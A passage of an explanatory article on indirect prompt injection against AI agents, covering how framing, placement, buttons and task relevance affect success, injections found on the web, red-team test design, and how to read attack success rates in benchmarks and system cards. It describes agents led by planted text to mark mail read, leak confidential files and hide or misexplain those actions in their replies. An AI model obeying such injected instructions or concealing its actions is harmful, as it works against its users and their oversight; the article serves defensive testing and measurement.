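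The principles of persuasion mattered somewhat less, with success rates ranging from 18% for appeals to a shared identity to 32% for claims that others had already complied. Their ranking also varied by model. Appeals to authority accounted for the most successes on DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, while offers of something in return succeeded most often on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### A large gap in a small sample

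Experiments on wording need more trials than one might expect. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini, an older small model, on 20 office tasks in which the first tool's output contained an injection. The requested action stayed the same while the framing changed. Injections that claimed authority succeeded in 12 of 20 trials (60%), and plainly worded ones in 5 of 20 (25%).

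Rashidi's statistical test of the 35-point gap gives p = 0.054, which means that if framing made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear about 5% of the time. The size of the effect is even less certain. A standard 95% interval for the gap runs from about 4 to 58 points, so the true effect could be small or very large.

Rashidi also calculated how many trials the comparison would have needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the usual 5% threshold, each condition needs about

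$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

trials. With rates of 0.60 and 0.25, this gives 28. Because the squared difference is in the denominator, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number. A gap of 5 points, like the one between authority and an appeal to the user's benefit (55%), would need more than 1,500 trials per condition.

Plain wording probably did do worse than at least one alternative on the model in this experiment, though 20 trials are too few to show by how much. Assigning the agent a new role succeeded in 15 of 20 trials, and the same test gives p of about 0.004 for that framing against the plain one. Rashidi did not report this comparison, having compared the other framings only with authority. Picking the most extreme pair after seeing the results exaggerates the evidence, but p is still about 0.02 after multiplying by six, the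 number of possible pairs.

### Placement and repetition

In the Gemini test, Li and colleagues moved the same instruction to four places in the paper. Pulipaka and colleagues tested five positions in a document, but with a defence that put markers around the document labelling it untrusted and added a reminder after it. They adapted their attack to this defence. The table compares the two studies. For the second, it uses the results for false facts about the user's preferences and character.

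| Position | Gemini 3 Flash, score raised | Kimi K2.6, fact saved | GPT-5.5, fact saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 73% | 6% | 3% |
| One quarter in | 58% | 61% | 8% |
| Middle | 58% | 58% | 8% |
| Three quarters in | not tested | 53% | 7% |
| End | 91% | 3% | 4% |

On Gemini, injections at the start or end of the text worked best. Older experiments similarly found that models made better use of information near the start or end of a long prompt. On Kimi, injections in those positions almost always failed. The defence may explain the difference, because text at either end is next to the markers or the reminder. In a separate test of six smaller open models, apparently without the markers, position hardly mattered. Injections at the end succeeded in 35% of 750 trials and those at a random point in 32%. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) also moved an injection to the top, middle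 and bottom of a source while keeping its style fixed, and found that the effect of position depended on the agent.

For agents, placement also affects whether the model reads the text. When Rashidi moved the injection from the first tool's output to later ones, the success rate fell from 60% to 20% at the second tool and 10% at the third. But in 13 of the 20 trials at each later position, the agent finished its task before reaching the injection. When it did read the injection, it obeyed in 12 of 18 trials at the first tool, 4 of 7 at the second and 2 of 7 at the third. The agent may have become more resistant as it went on, but seven trials per position are too few to show this.

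Korgul and colleagues found a similar effect of exposure on a copy of LinkedIn, where injections succeeded most often in the place where a model was most likely to look for its answer. They asked three open models to find out whether a job candidate had permission to work in the EU. Injections in the candidate's About section succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 29% in the recommendations, 9% in one of the candidate's posts and 4% in a random post. When the user told the model to look in the About section, the rate there rose to 59% and the rates elsewhere fell.

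Repeating the instruction didn't help. Li and colleagues put one, three, five, seven or nine copies in a paper, and the score rose for 58%, 47%, 52%, 48% and 51% of papers respectively. The single copy seems to have been a quarter of the way through the paper, since its results are identical to those for that position. The test therefore doesn't rule out that repetition helps when the copies are spread over better positions.

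### Buttons, links and the user's task

The same persuasive text can come with a button or a hyperlink. Of the 948 successful attacks in TRAP, 735 used buttons, but this is not a fair comparison because TRAP assigned buttons to some tasks and hyperlinks to others. TRAP therefore ran a controlled test on one email task, using 35 pairs of injections that differed only in whether they used a button or a hyperlink.

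| Model | Button | Hyperlink |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 46% | 6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 46% | 6% |

This is one of the largest and most consistent effects in any of these studies, although it comes from a single task. The agents received each page as an accessibility tree, the structured text description that screen readers use, in which a button is an element labelled "button", so the effect probably has little to do with how a button looks. Agents may have learned that pressing buttons completes a task on the web, while links often lead away from it.

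Korgul and colleagues also changed up to a fifth of an injection's words to refer to the user's task, which should make it harder to reject as irrelevant. This raised the average success rate across six models from 3% to 19% on a calendar task and from 7% to 17% on a food delivery task. The effect on the food delivery task varied by model. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 0% to 31%, GPT-5 stayed at 0%, and DeepSeek-R1 fell from 23% to 20%. Each of these figures comes from 35 trials. Both tasks started well below the benchmark's average success rate of 25%, so the same change might raise success less on other tasks.

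### Differences between models and applications

The choice of model mattered as much as most of these features. In TRAP, attack success rates ranged from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1. Llama 4 Maverick had the second-lowest rate, 17%, but a model that has trouble using a website will also have trouble carrying out an attacker's instructions on it. When there was no attack, Llama 4 Maverick completed only 22% of its tasks, compared with 89% for GPT-5.

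Injections that worked on GPT-5 also worked on the other models 82.5% of the time on average, while those that worked on DeepSeek-R1 carried over only 39% of the time. Strong and weak models therefore seem to share some weaknesses, but part of the overlap may come from the tasks. Of GPT-5's 80 failures, 77 involved buttons, so the shared weakness could mainly involve buttons too.

In the reviewing study, one fixed instruction raised the scores of 76% of low-scoring papers on Gemini 3 Flash and under 10% on GPT-5.4. Some of the increases on GPT-5.4 may be ordinary prompt sensitivity, since adding any sentence to a paper could change its score. The effect also depended on the set of papers. With the same instruction and rating scale, GPT-4o mini raised the scores of 92% of low-scoring papers from one year of a conference and 26% from another year.

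Some apparent differences between models come from the applications they run in. Pulipaka and colleagues rebuilt the environments of three commercial assistants, each with its own system prompt, memory tool and way of presenting documents, and ran each company's model in all three. The table shows how often the same kind of attack planted a false memory in 100 cases.

| Model | ChatGPT-style | Claude-style | Gemini-style |
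|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 3% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 36% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 46% | 80% |

GPT-5.5 was the most vulnerable model when each was tested in its own company's environment, but the most resistant in the other two environments. The experiment changed the whole environment at once, so it can't show which part was responsible. Claude's resistance didn't come only from its environment. In the ChatGPT-style one, it still rejected 44% of the false memories meant to change its actions rather than its conversation, while GPT-5.5 rejected 6% and Gemini none.

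Resistance also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 saved the false memory in 24% of trials with a direct request, but it never followed an injection in Rashidi's office tasks. In 9 of the 20 trials with the injection in the first tool's output, it called no tools and so never received the injected text. In the other 11, it called at least one tool and didn't follow the instruction.

### Injections on the public web

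Researchers write most of the injections in these experiments. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari et al., 2026) looked for those that people put on websites, searching 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl. It found 12,075 confirmed injections on 9,676 pages (about eight in every million) and 285 hosts (about one in 87,000).

Site operators had placed 81% of the injections on their own sites. Another 18% were in material that people had posted on someone else's platform, such as job adverts, and 2% were in comments and other user contributions. The researchers added injections from two smaller sources, bringing the total to 15,387, and sorted them all by purpose. Some had more than one purpose.

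| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt or corrupt an AI system's output | 8,894 |
| Restrict the use of content or personal data | 4,093 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Most of these injections are attempts by websites to resist software that harvests their content, and few try to steal from anyone's assistant. The injections also persist. Of the pages that the Internet Archive had saved a year earlier, 66% already contained one at that time. People rarely see them because 87% are invisible in a browser, usually because they are in parts of the page's code or delivery information that it doesn't display.

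In this collection, 99% of injections contain an instruction to abandon the current task. This is partly because Khodayari and colleagues searched for 3,963 phrases typical of known attacks. Their search would have missed most injections that were subtler, in other languages or in images, and any that a site shows only to AI agents, so they treat their counts as a lower bound. Even so, the most common kind they found uses the approach that did worst in TRAP.

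Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Google has run a similar search over two to three billion pages a month, covering blogs, forums and other static sites but not social media. According to SecurityWeek, Google found pranks, attempts to deter AI agents, search engine optimisation and helpful guidance, along with some malicious attacks. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google's report as saying that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Readers can tell little about the size of the threat from that growth rate without the underlying count. Google attributed most of what it found to individuals who seemed to be experimenting or joking and who did not use the advanced methods in recent research.

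### Plain text and markup

Software converts a web page into text before a model reads it, and the format of that text affects whether an injection works. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 different injections from their collection and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them in each of four formats, a total of 5,200 runs. Plain text drops all the markup, HTML keeps the page's code, a snapshot describes the page as a browser displays it, and the raw response adds the delivery information that the server sends with the page.

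| Format | Model followed the injection | Model failed to produce a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The researchers think markup helps models resist injections because it shows that an instruction is in a comment or otherwise hidden. Plain text removes these clues, so a hidden instruction looks like any other sentence. Small models were the most affected, following 8.0% of the injections in plain text, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups.

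HTML and raw responses appear safer partly because long pages overflowed some models' context windows, causing those runs to fail. Without the failed runs, the injection success rates are about 1.4% for HTML and 0.3% for raw responses, still well below the rate for plain text. This correction is rough because the small models were the most likely both to fail and to obey injections. The four formats are also hard to compare because they contain different text. For example, an injection in the delivery information reaches the model only in the raw response.

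In six runs, the model pointed out the malicious instruction but still followed it, an example of the knowledge–action gap that Dong and colleagues described.

These rates are low, but the task was only to write a summary, and the injections were mostly crude. A developer who converts pages to plain text to save tokens may discard the evidence that would let the model recognise a hidden instruction, unless the software removes hidden text first.

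### What to vary in a test

Some patterns recur across models. Clear requests succeed more often than vague ones, and text on the agent's path through its task succeeds more often than text off that path. Telling a model to ignore its instructions adds little and may help it recognise an attack, so a test suite made up of such phrases will make an application look safer than it is. Buttons worked better than links on all three models tested, but none of these studies checked this on a second task under the same controls.

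The best position in a document, the most persuasive appeal and the ranking of models all changed with the circumstances, so defenders can't take them from a published table. Defenders need to test injections in the application they intend to run, with its own system prompt, page format and defences switched on, and vary the wording, position, page element and relevance to the task. Pulipaka and colleagues' defence shows why defences should be on during testing. With it, the same attack on Kimi succeeded 3% of the time at the end of the document and 58% of the time in the middle, so a tester who tried only the end would have underestimated the risk.

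## How do red teamers test for weaknesses, and how should a success rate be read?

Red teamers are authorised to attack a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve a stated goal. This rate depends on the attacker's skill, the number of tries, the task and the software around the model, so valid tests of the same model can produce rates as different as 3% and 91%.

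### Planning a test

A red team that wants to test the email assistant first needs written permission from the company that runs it, and probably from the providers of the model and the mail service, since the test uses their systems too. The permission should set limits, such as using a test account with invented messages, and with tools that can't reach real people. A successful injection makes the assistant take real actions, so a careless test could harm its users.

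The team then lists every source that can write into the prompt and marks the injection points.

| Text in the prompt | Who can write it | Can a stranger inject here? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's instructions | The company | Not unless the company copies outside text into them |
| User's request | The owner of the inbox | Only if the owner pastes in someone else's text |
| Messages, including subject lines and sender names | Anyone with the address | Yes |
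| Attachments | Anyone with the address | Yes, if the assistant opens them |
| Saved memories | The assistant | Indirectly, if an earlier message influenced what it saved |

Red teamers can easily miss sources of injected instructions that seem private, such as a user's own folder. The technology news site VentureBeat describes an attack that the security company PromptArmor demonstrated on Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work. The user had connected a folder of confidential files, and a file that the attacker had written and planted there made the assistant send some of the confidential files to an outsider.

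Red teamers next define a threat model, a statement of what the attacker controls and knows. A stranger can send the assistant's user an email but normally can't see the system prompt or the assistant's replies. A more capable attacker might have a copy of the product to practise on. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, its published report on the model's testing, describes some tests that deliberately favour the attacker, who trains on the test scenarios and gets 200 attempts at each. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually have neither advantage, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. A high success rate under these conditions reveals a weakness but doesn't predict how often attacks will succeed in practice.

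Before testing, the team defines failure as an action it can observe. For the email assistant, failure could mean that the "mark as read" tool runs on a message the user didn't ask to change. A program can check the log for this, whereas two people might disagree about whether a reply "seems influenced". To test for misleading summaries, the team can put one urgent message in the test inbox and check whether the summary mentions it.

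The log should also record whether the model read the injected text, since Rashidi's agent often finished its task before reaching the text. For its browser tests, Anthropic chose environments where the model always encounters the attack, and a program checks whether the attack worked.

A clean control is the same inbox and request without the injected instruction. Suppose the assistant marks the important message as read in 10 of 100 runs with the injection and in 4 of 100 clean runs. The injection may then account for only six points of the 10% success rate, and a six-point difference could easily be chance. The control also shows how well the assistant does its job when nobody is attacking it.

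The team then changes one factor at a time, such as the wording or position of the message, and repeats each version enough times to separate its effect from ordinary variation. This can be difficult because a setting can change without the tester noticing. Gray Swan, a security company that tests models for Anthropic, labelled some of its tests of Claude 5 models "without thinking", meaning that the model answered without a chain of thought. The models were in fact thinking, because the default behaviour of Anthropic's programming interface had changed. In results Anthropic later corrected, the "without thinking" attack success rate for Claude Opus 5 operating a computer through its screen went from 0.39% to 3.57%, although other changes to the test may explain part of the increase. Testers should therefore record the settings a service actually used as well as the ones they intended.

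Finally, the team privately reports its findings to the companies that can fix the problem, with enough detail to reproduce the failure, and gives them time to respond. When it publishes, it can give the counts, settings and type of attack without releasing text that works. Withholding that text matters because attacks often carry over between models, as Korgul and colleagues found. After a fix, the team should repeat both the attack and the clean control, since an assistant that refuses to read any email would resist the attack but fail the control.

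### AgentDojo

In 2024 Debenedetti and colleagues published AgentDojo, a benchmark with a shared set of simulated tools and data, so that researchers wouldn't have to build a realistic inbox, bank account or travel site for every study. Dong and colleagues tested their probes on it. AgentDojo has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals across four settings. Pairing every task with every goal in the same setting gives 629 test cases.

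After each run, separate programs check whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker achieved their goal. They mostly check the final state of the simulated world, such as whether a payment has gone to the attacker's account. An agent that sent the payment therefore fails even if it apologises in its reply.

Four outcomes are possible, and each means something different for the email assistant.

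| | Attacker's goal not achieved | Attacker's goal achieved |
|---|---|---|
| User's task completed | A correct list of urgent messages, with nothing marked as read | A correct list, with the important message marked as read |
| User's task not completed | A refusal, or a failure unrelated to the attack | The agent drops the request and works for the attacker |

The attack success rate counts both cases in the right-hand column. The upper one is harder for a user to notice because the reply looks normal. AgentDojo also reports utility under attack, the share of cases in which the agent completes the user's task without carrying out the attack (the top left cell), and benign utility, the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack.

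Someone choosing a defence needs all three. If a filter cuts the attack success rate from 30% to 5%, but utility under attack falls from 60% to 40%, many of the attacks it blocks now end in failed tasks. That might be a bad trade for an assistant that only sorts newsletters, but it would probably be worth it for one that can make payments.

Researchers can add their own attacks and defences to AgentDojo, but a study that uses only the supplied attacks measures resistance only to those attacks. Anthropic warns that such fixed collections can give false confidence. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also reports that the company's models already score close to perfect on most public injection benchmarks. A benchmark with scores that high can still show that a model has got worse, but not which of two strong models is safer.

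### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can often try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance that all $k$ attempts fail is $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$P_k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack succeeded against the model 4.7% of the time in a Gray Swan benchmark. The formula would give success rates of 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred, but the reported figures were 33.6% and 63%.

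The formula goes wrong because it gives every scenario the same chance of failure. Suppose there are $m$ scenarios, and an attempt at scenario $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$. The share of scenarios that an attacker can expect to break within $k$ attempts is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big[1-(1-p_i)^k\big] \;\le\; 1-(1-\bar p)^k$$

where $\bar p$ is the average of the $p_i$. The two sides are equal only if $k$ is 1 or all the scenarios are equally vulnerable. Otherwise the successes pile up in the weak scenarios, and breaking a scenario for the fifth time doesn't add to the number of scenarios broken.

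The Opus 4.5 figures closely fit a simple model in which attacks never work in 37% of scenarios and succeed 7.5% of the time in the other 63%.

| Attempts | All scenarios equally weak | Two kinds of scenario | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 34% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 63% |

The 63% and 7.5% are chosen to match the first and last reported figures, so only the middle row tests the model. The model's fit also doesn't prove that the remaining scenarios are safe, since a success rate of one in ten thousand there would match the figures just as well. Similar attacks could also produce the same gap, because an attempt that closely resembles a failed one will probably fail too.

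In the computer-use tests of Opus 5, the attacker made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios. When the model used a chain of thought, 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, and Anthropic reports that all 15 were in one scenario. If every attempt had had the same chance, the successes should have been spread across about nine scenarios.

A developer can inspect a single scenario in which 7.5% of attempts succeed and perhaps fix it by restricting one tool, whereas a uniform success rate of 0.54% would call for a general improvement to the model. The average doesn't distinguish between these cases, so a useful report gives both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios with at least one success.

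The formula can also underestimate the danger because it assumes that $p$ stays constant. An attacker who learns from each failure may have a better chance on the fiftieth attempt than on the first.

On the other hand, a real attacker may not get fifty attempts. Suppose that each failed attempt has a probability $d$ of being noticed, after which the defenders shut the attacker out. The chance of succeeding before that happens is

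$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,d}$$

With $p$ at 4.7% and $d$ at 10%, this comes to 33%, no matter how many attempts the attacker is willing to make. If nobody is watching, $d$ is zero and the attacker eventually succeeds. The number of attempts to plan for therefore depends on the monitoring as well as the model.

Some attackers don't need a particular victim. Anthropic gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes. If it works on 0.1% of the assistants that read it, the attacker can expect to compromise one inbox without trying anyone twice. The relevant success rate for this kind of attack is the rate for a single attempt, while the rate after many attempts is more relevant when a determined attacker has one target.

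### What zero successes can show

A test with no successful attacks doesn't show that the true rate is zero. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no successes in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval:

$$p_{\max} = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

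The approximation is good once $n$ is above about 30. No attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 11 trials of Rashidi's office tasks, but that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to 24%. Showing that a rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a success.

In Anthropic's browser test, no attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1 when it ran with auto mode, a set of safeguards that screens incoming text for injections and blocks dangerous actions. The test had 110 scenarios with ten attempts each. Setting $n$ to all 1,100 attempts would give an upper bound of 0.27%, but attempts at the same scenario are not independent. It's safer to treat each scenario as one trial, so that $n$ is 110 and the upper bound is 2.7% on the share of scenarios that ten such attempts could break.

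Even this bound applies only to scenarios and attacks like the ones in the test. Anthropic generated these attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and reused them on the newer ones. An attacker who developed attacks against Fable 5.1 with auto mode on might find a weakness that the reused attacks missed, and repeating the same test would not reveal it.

### The same model in different settings

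In February 2026, VentureBeat compared two results from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without extra safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface and used a chain of thought, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

If the coding test consisted of 200 attempts in total, the upper bound on its success rate is 1.5%. At that rate, another 200 attempts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one success, so a run with no successes is weak evidence that the next run of the same length will also have none. In Anthropic's later cards, the 200 attempts are per scenario. If the same is true here, there were more attempts and the upper bound is lower.

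The graphical results again suggest that the failures were concentrated in some scenarios. If each attempt independently had a 17.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would exceed 78.6% by the eighth attempt, but the actual rate was only 78.6% after 200. The figures 78.6% and 57.1% match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, the number of computer-use scenarios in Anthropic's later cards. If the figures do come from 14 scenarios, three withstood all 200 attempts even without safeguards, and the safeguards fully protected another three. With so few scenarios, a standard 95% interval for the 78.6% runs from about 52% to 92%.

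VentureBeat presents this as the same attack moved from a narrow setting to a broad one, and concludes that the narrow setting is safer. The later cards describe separate scenarios for coding and computer use, so the tasks and attacks probably changed along with the interface. The conclusion also hasn't held up as a general rule, because in September 2026 a stronger attacker did far better against Claude models in coding than the attacker in the computer-use test did.

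### The latest figures

The next table, from the Fable 5.1 card of September 2026, gives the share of attempts that succeeded when the models used a chain of thought. The coding and computer-use attacks came from Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which refines its attacks by trying them on models. Probes are classifiers that inspect tool results for injections before the model acts on them.

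| Test | Sonnet 5 | Opus 5 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 0.3% | 2.68% | 9.70% | 9.26% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 19.47% | 90.93% | 86.87% | 56.87% |
| Coding, stronger attacker, probes on | 15.76% | 18.21% | 34.09% | 12.80% |
| Computer use | 2.25% | 0.18% | 2.50% | 0.07% |
| Browser | 0.28% | 2.09% | 6.04% | 2.64% |
| Browser, auto mode on | 0% | 0% | 0.09% | 0% |

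The two coding attackers were tested on the same 40 scenarios. Gray Swan trained the stronger one for longer and on a wider variety of attacks, and the success rate against Opus 5 rose from 2.68% to 90.93%. Opus 5 did better than Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker but much worse than Fable 5.1 against the stronger one. A low rate can therefore mean that the attacker was weak, and a reader can't tell this from the rate alone. Anthropic describes the stronger attacker as a stress test rather than a realistic threat, since it trained on the scenarios used to score it, but plans to make it the main coding test.

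The probes look less effective when successes are counted by scenario instead of by attempt. With the probes on, the share of successful attempts against Opus 5 fell from 90.93% to 18.21%, but the stronger attacker still broke all 40 scenarios within its 200 attempts. The probes would protect most people who met one such attack, but they would not have stopped an attacker who could keep trying.

Opus 5.5 came out later in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports that it roughly matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test in the card, but is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. Claude Fable 5.2 followed in November. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reviews its system card, which again has a section on prompt injection in agents. The table therefore describes models that Anthropic has already replaced.

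### Which model gave the answer?

The coding figures for Fable 5.1 mostly measure an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. When Anthropic's classifiers flag a request to Fable 5.1 as a cybersecurity risk, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Coding attacks often look like hacking, so they set off the classifier. In the test with the earlier attacker, Opus 4.8 produced 95% of the valid responses counted as Fable 5.1's.

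With the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 handled about 64% of the requests, and Fable 5.1 answered the other 2,826 itself. All the successful attacks were on requests that Opus 4.8 handled. Since 57% of all attempts succeeded, Opus 4.8 must have failed in nearly 90% of the attempts it handled.

The classifier chose which requests Fable 5.1 answered and may have diverted the attacks that would have worked best, so the result doesn't show that the model is almost immune. Testing that would require running the same attacks with the fallback switched off. The figure that includes the fallback is still the relevant one for customers, because it describes the service they get, but a researcher who wants to know whether training has improved the model needs the figure without it.

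Because of the fallback, a developer can also change the score without changing the model. If Anthropic made the cybersecurity classifier less sensitive, Fable 5.1 would answer more of the requests itself, and its published rate might fall for that reason alone.

### Why the rates don't form a ranking

Even a single model's figures can vary between months. These are the results for Opus 5 in two of Anthropic's cards, published less than six weeks apart.

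| Test of Opus 5 | July 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's benchmark, success within 15 attempts | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Coding, earlier attacker, with thinking | 0.56% | 2.68% |
| Computer use, with thinking | 0.54% | 0.18% |
| Browser, with thinking | 3.70% | 2.09% |

Between the two cards, Gray Swan's benchmark gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the browser test shrank from 129 environments to 110. The September tests also included the fallback to older models, which probably explains most of the rise in coding, since Opus 4.8 gave 57% of the valid responses there. The computer-use figures are 15 and 5 successes out of 2,800, all in one scenario each time, so a small change in the results for that scenario could account for the difference. Taking one figure from each card could make Opus 5 look better or worse than a rival even if neither model had changed.

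Comparisons between developers are harder still, because they publish different measures. VentureBeat compared the documents for Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 and found that only Anthropic gave success rates by type of environment and by number of attempts. OpenAI gave benchmark scores, and Google reported improvements over its earlier models without absolute rates. Readers cannot convert a benchmark score or a relative improvement into the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts.

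Gray Swan's benchmark comes closest to a fair comparison because it tests every model with attacks from the same pool. The pool contains 1,804 attacks from public competitions, which Gray Swan selected because they worked on several models. In the September version, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of success against Fable 5.1 and 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from any other developer. For most of the other models, the chance was between 24% and 53%.

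A gap of this size probably reflects a real difference, but the test conditions were not identical. The Claude models ran without protections specific to prompt injection but with Anthropic's classifiers for cybersecurity and biology. Gray Swan tested the other developers' models through their public services, which may add their own safeguards. Competition participants also tailor their attacks to the models they target, which puts those models at a disadvantage when the attacks later become a benchmark. Anthropic therefore leaves those models out.

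Small differences between the best-scoring models are less reliable than large ones. Fable 5.1's result comes from five successful attacks in 7,124 runs, a rate of 0.07%, with a 95% interval from about 0.02% to 0.16% even if every run was independent. The average also depends on the mix of tasks. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 4.1% of the time when Fable 5.1 operated a graphical interface, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% when it used other tools. A benchmark with more graphical tasks would have given the same model a worse score. A company whose assistant only reads email through a tool would learn more from the 0.0% figure than from the average.

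## What have human and automated red teamers found?

Gray Swan's benchmark reuses attacks from public competitions, in which anyone can try prompt injections on anonymous models for prize money. The company held a large competition in late 2025 with the UK and US governments' AI institutes and several model developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded.

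### What the attackers could see and control

The competition had 41 scenarios: 18 with agents that call tools, 15 with coding agents and 8 with agents that operate a computer through its screen. Every scenario started partway through a task, when the user had already made a request and the agent had just received outside content with a gap for the attacker's text. One scenario is almost the same as the email example, except that the message the attacker wants marked as read is about a contract deadline.

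Participants could read the whole conversation so far. They knew exactly which action they had to cause, including details such as the email's ID, but couldn't see the full descriptions of the agent's tools. They could also watch how the agent responded, revise their text and try again. Real attackers usually know much less, so Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. A more skilled attacker with the same information could still exceed those rates.

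In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its visible reply gave the user no sign of it. The researchers required this concealment because users tend to read an agent's final answer and not the long log of its steps. Some scenarios also required the reply to mislead the user, for example by giving a false reason for what the agent had done. A program checked the action, and a language model scored the reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, with a pass mark of 7. Thirty-two scenarios used both checks, seven used only the action check and two used only the reply check.

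### How often attacks succeeded

Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1.0%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (1.3%) were also near the bottom of the range, and Kimi K2 was in the middle at 4.8%. Every model failed at least some scenarios. Participants broke all of those they tried on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 13 of 37 on Opus 4.5. (The published rates leave out four scenarios from a trial round.)

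These rates count every attempt, including the three-quarters that participants never submitted for judging. Across all the models, 3.2% of attempts succeeded. Dividing the number of successes by the number of submissions would give 12.8%.

The rates are also lower because an attack counts only if the model's reply hides it. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply hid the attack in about 53% of those cases, which gives the 8.5%. For Opus 4.5, the reply hid the attack in only 24% of such cases, so the model must have carried out the action in about 2% of attempts, four times the published rate. A reply that reveals the attack helps if the user can undo the damage, but not much if the agent has already sent a confidential file to a stranger.

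Attacks succeeded most often against agents that call tools, at 4.8% of attempts, compared with 3.1% for computer use and 2.5% for coding. Dziemian and colleagues built the coding scenarios from real transcripts, and suggest that these looked more like the models' safety training material. If so, the artificial tool scenarios may overstate the risk. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception to the ranking, with attacks succeeding in 16.2% of attempts when it operated a computer.

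General ability did not reliably predict resistance to attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score about 85% on a set of very hard science questions, but attacks succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini. The correlation between these scores and attack success rates was −0.31, which could easily be chance with only 13 models.

The comparison between models is fairly sound for a competition, because participants saw random names instead of the models' real names, and most models faced between 130 and 160 different people. But the 50 most active participants account for about 88% of the activity, so the rates mostly reflect what a few dozen people chose to try. Also, only three models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote out a chain of thought. The organisers asked for developers' separate filters to be switched off.

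### Why attacks on robust models transfer

After the competition, the researchers took 2,679 successful attacks, with at most nine for each combination of model and scenario, and ran them on all the other models. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weakest models, never succeeded on Opus 4.5 and succeeded 1% of the time on Sonnet 4.5.

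Dziemian and colleagues think attacks that overcome strong safety training exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions, while simpler attacks suffice for weak models. That may be right, but some asymmetry would appear even without any difference in kind. Suppose people tried the same pool of attacks on a strong model and a weak one. Then

$$P(\text{beats weak} \mid \text{beats strong}) = \frac{P(\text{beats both})}{P(\text{beats strong})}, \qquad P(\text{beats strong} \mid \text{beats weak}) = \frac{P(\text{beats both})}{P(\text{beats weak})}$$

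The number of attacks that beat both models is the same in either direction, so attacks transfer less often from the model that is easier to beat, because more attacks beat it in total. With success rates of 0.5% for Opus 4.5 and 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, at most 6% of the attacks that beat Gemini could also beat Opus, whereas all of those that beat Opus could beat Gemini. This is only a rough guide because participants didn't try identical attacks on every model, but it shows that a low transfer rate from Gemini to Opus should be expected.

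The high success rate of Opus 4.5 attacks on other models is more informative, because it doesn't follow from the arithmetic. These attacks worked on other models about as reliably as many attacks do when repeated on the model they first beat. For the Claude and GPT models, such repeats succeeded at least half the time. If the attacks had relied on quirks of Opus 4.5, they could have failed on every other model.

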